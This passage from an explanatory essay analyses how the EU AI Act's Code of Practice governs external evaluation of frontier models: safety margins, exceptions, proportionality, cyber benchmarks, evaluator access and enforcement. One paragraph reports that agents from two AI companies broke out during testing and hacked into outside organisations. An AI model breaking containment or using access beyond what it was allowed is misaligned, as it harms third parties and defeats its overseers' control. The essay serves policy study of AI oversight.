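Weak testing should also make it harder for a company to justify releasing a model. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. In the earlier example of a 40-hour limit and time horizons that could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, the measured time horizon would have to be below about 17 hours. A more accurate measurement would let the company release a model with a measured time horizon closer to the limit, which gives it a reason to pay for better testing. But the Code does not specify how large the margin should be, so a company could choose a small one.

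### Exceptions

A company can skip external evaluation of a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The older model must have been through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and the company must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
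- Its scores on light, state-of-the-art benchmarks are no higher than the older model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

A small benchmark cannot show that two scores are equal within a negligible margin. If two models get the same score on 100 tasks, with one run per task, their true scores could still differ by about 13 points in either direction, under the assumptions used earlier to compare two models. Narrowing this to 2 points would take about 4,000 tasks. The Code tells companies to allow for measurement error but sets no minimum number of tasks.

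A company can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early and could not appoint qualified ones. The Code's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then count the lack of external evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Smaller firms can send the regulator less detailed reports and can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, for help with external evaluation. The Code still requires them to test their models, which seems right because a dangerous model from a small firm can do as much harm as one from a large firm.

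### Proportionality

The regulator cannot simply demand the most thorough test available, because EU law requires public measures to be proportionate. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Office, explain how this principle could apply to AI evaluations. A requirement to run a particular evaluation has to be:

- **suitable**, so that the evaluation gives at least a minimum amount of information about the risk;
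- **necessary**, so that no other evaluation is at least as effective with less burden;
- **balanced**, so that the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

An evaluation's suitability depends on its informational value, which Mougan and colleagues judge by four criteria. A realistic evaluation reproduces the conditions of actual use, such as incomplete information and unusual system settings. A sensitive one can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it cannot be so easy that every model passes or so hard that every model fails. A specific one measures an ability that matters for a particular route to harm. A rigorous one is valid and reliable by the standards of measurement science.

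The Code defines rigour in similar terms, as internal validity (the result is correct for the conditions tested), external validity (the result also holds in other conditions) and reproducibility. Before the Code existed, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed these three standards for the EU and a fourth, portability, which Appendix 3 does not list.

Mougan and colleagues plot effectiveness against burden to decide which evaluations are necessary. Each testing method is a curve, because evaluators can get more information from it by using more tasks or a better scaffold. Each further gain in information usually adds more burden than the last. Halving a margin of error, for example, takes four times as many tasks.

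The evaluations that reach each level of effectiveness with the least burden form a Pareto frontier, like HAL's frontier for accuracy and cost. An evaluation off this frontier is unnecessary in the legal sense, because a less burdensome one would be just as effective. Balancing then means choosing a point on the frontier. Courts give regulators some discretion over such choices when the choices depend on complex technical evidence.

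### Three tests of the same danger

Mougan and colleagues apply the scheme to one scenario, in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing methods:

| Method | How it works | Burden | Informational value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Shows the model the code segments that contain planted flaws | Low: self-contained, with a simple loop for repeated attempts | A failure is informative, but a success is only a weak sign of risk |
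| BountyBench | Sets tasks from across the attack process, in conditions closer to those of security experts | Higher: several connected systems to set up, and more computing | Shows how a model fails, and is less likely to be too easy or too hard |
| CyberGym | Sets a larger and more varied collection of flaws to find and exploit from start to finish | Apparently the highest | The most realistic and statistically precise |

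They rank the burdens without putting prices on them. In their judgement, each method is the least burdensome way to reach some level of effectiveness, so all three contribute to the frontier. None of the methods covers every kind of cyberattack, and all three leave out attacks on encryption itself, for example.

Some invented numbers show why failing an easy test can be more informative than passing it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model could carry out the real attack. A model with that ability would pass the easy test 95% of the time. One without it would still pass 60% of the time, because the test shows it where to look. After the test, the chance that the model has the ability is:

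| Result of the easy test | With thorough elicitation | With weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails | 3% | 13% |
| The model passes | 28% | 28% |

A pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 28%, which is a reason to run a harder test but not strong evidence of danger. A failure lowers it to 3%. The last column assumes that weak elicitation cuts both pass rates by a third. A pass then still raises the estimate to 28%, but a failure is much less reassuring, because a capable model may have failed because it lacked a good scaffold or enough tokens. An evaluator who wants to stop after a cheap test therefore needs to put more effort into elicitation than the test's low price suggests.

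Mougan and colleagues recommend moving to a more demanding test when the results are inconclusive, when they suggest a higher risk, or when the model solves so many tasks that the test can no longer measure improvement. Testing would continue until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues also think the precautionary principle in EU law should count heavily in favour of continuing.

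How much this approach saves depends on how many models fail the easy test. Suppose the easy test costs $5,000 and the demanding one costs $100,000. If half of all models fail the easy test, the average cost per model is $55,000. If only 5% fail, the average is $100,000, the same as giving every model only the demanding test. Cheap screening is therefore likely to save more on weaker models than on the strongest ones, which already solve nearly every task in some older cyber benchmarks.

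Under the Code, screening a model with light tests during training can trigger further work, but it cannot replace the full assessment before release. A company may leave out parts of that assessment only if it has already done them and the results still apply.

### Judging information and burden

Informational value has no agreed unit, so nobody can simply calculate which test is right. CyberGym has more tasks, so its score is more precise, while BountyBench shows in more detail where in an attack a model gets stuck. A regulator and a company could disagree about whether precision or detail matters more without either being wrong. Mougan and colleagues accept that the choice requires judgement and ask researchers to publish the burden and effectiveness of new evaluations so that others can compare them.

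A regulator could instead ask how likely a test's result is to change a company's decision about releasing a model. But the Code lets each company define its own risk thresholds, so a company that sets very high thresholds could argue that hardly any test would change its decision.

The burden of a test also depends on the company's revenue. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is 19% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, but 0.02% for one that takes in $10 billion. Proportionality could therefore excuse a small company from a test that a large one must run on an equally dangerous model. But the burden is weighed against the risk, so a small company with a very dangerous model should still have to do some testing.

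Mougan and colleagues add that the regulator should consider how far a company's constraints are "self-inflicted". They give no example, but a tight launch schedule is an obvious one. A company that plans to release a model a week after finishing it has a weak case for calling four weeks of external testing excessive.

### Too strict or too lenient

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty has some force, because Appendix 3 repeatedly uses words such as "adequate" and "state-of-the-art", and a company cannot know in advance which tests the regulator will accept. State-of-the-art testing also becomes more expensive as models improve. But refusing to sign does not remove the uncertainty, because Article 55 still applies.

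Critics who want stricter rules object to the same vagueness. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code promises external evaluators "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. They propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sending questions and reading answers, with basic background information | Minor updates, or models with low risk |
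| 2 | Some view of the model's internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Significant jumps in ability |
| 3 | Full access to the model's internal workings, with comprehensive information | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

Clearer levels would help companies as well as evaluators, since both would spend less time negotiating.

Another weakness is that companies choose their own external evaluators, who may want to be invited back. The Code offers some protection once a model is on the market. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. But by then the evaluators can no longer influence the decision to release the model.

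The regulator's resources are limited too. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small staff is another reason to use screening tests that take little work, but it also makes it harder for the regulator to notice when a company's own screening was weak.

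### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, it can now request information, obtain access to models and require companies to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, far more than the cost of any evaluation described so far.

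The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission still says its first choice is to hold informal technical discussions with companies.

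Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked into outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

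The agents broke out during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers say the Act does not apply to testing because of its research exemption. If they are right, the Act could require a company to test a model before release but give the Commission little power over accidents during the test. The Code is broader and calls for companies to manage risks throughout development.

The European Commission can also run its own evaluations. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand a model's weights, its source code and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state. It can ask for all the access that the company's employees have, and more. It can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can have independent experts do the work, but it must consider whether they had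 a contract with the company in the previous 12 months.

The Commission may also set a minimum processing capacity, which would solve the problem of evaluators sharing a small usage allowance. The AI Security Institute's 535 cyber runs, at up to 50 million tokens each, use at most 26.75 billion tokens. To finish them in five days and leave the other 15 business days for preparation and analysis, evaluators would need about 3.7 million tokens a minute, more than seven times each group's share in the earlier example.

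Guidance on how to use these powers is still developing. The AI Office has proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* defines independence as freedom from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July and published a report of the meeting in October. Some participants had concerns, and the office says its views may change. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute describes guidance, agreed between government institutes, on how outside evaluators can improve elicitation and make their results comparable.

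### A voluntary standard and a yearly audit

AEF-1 is a standard for external evaluations that sets minimum operating conditions, such as giving evaluators enough technical access to assess what they are testing. Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify which kind of access each test requires. It therefore leaves open much the same question as the Code. It could still save time if evaluators and companies started from it instead of negotiating every term. Unlike under the AI Act, no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it.

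Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the law the first in any American state to do so. An annual audit gives outsiders a regular date to plan for and more time than they usually get before a release. But it could not replace testing each model before its release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, and at that pace a company would release five models between audits.
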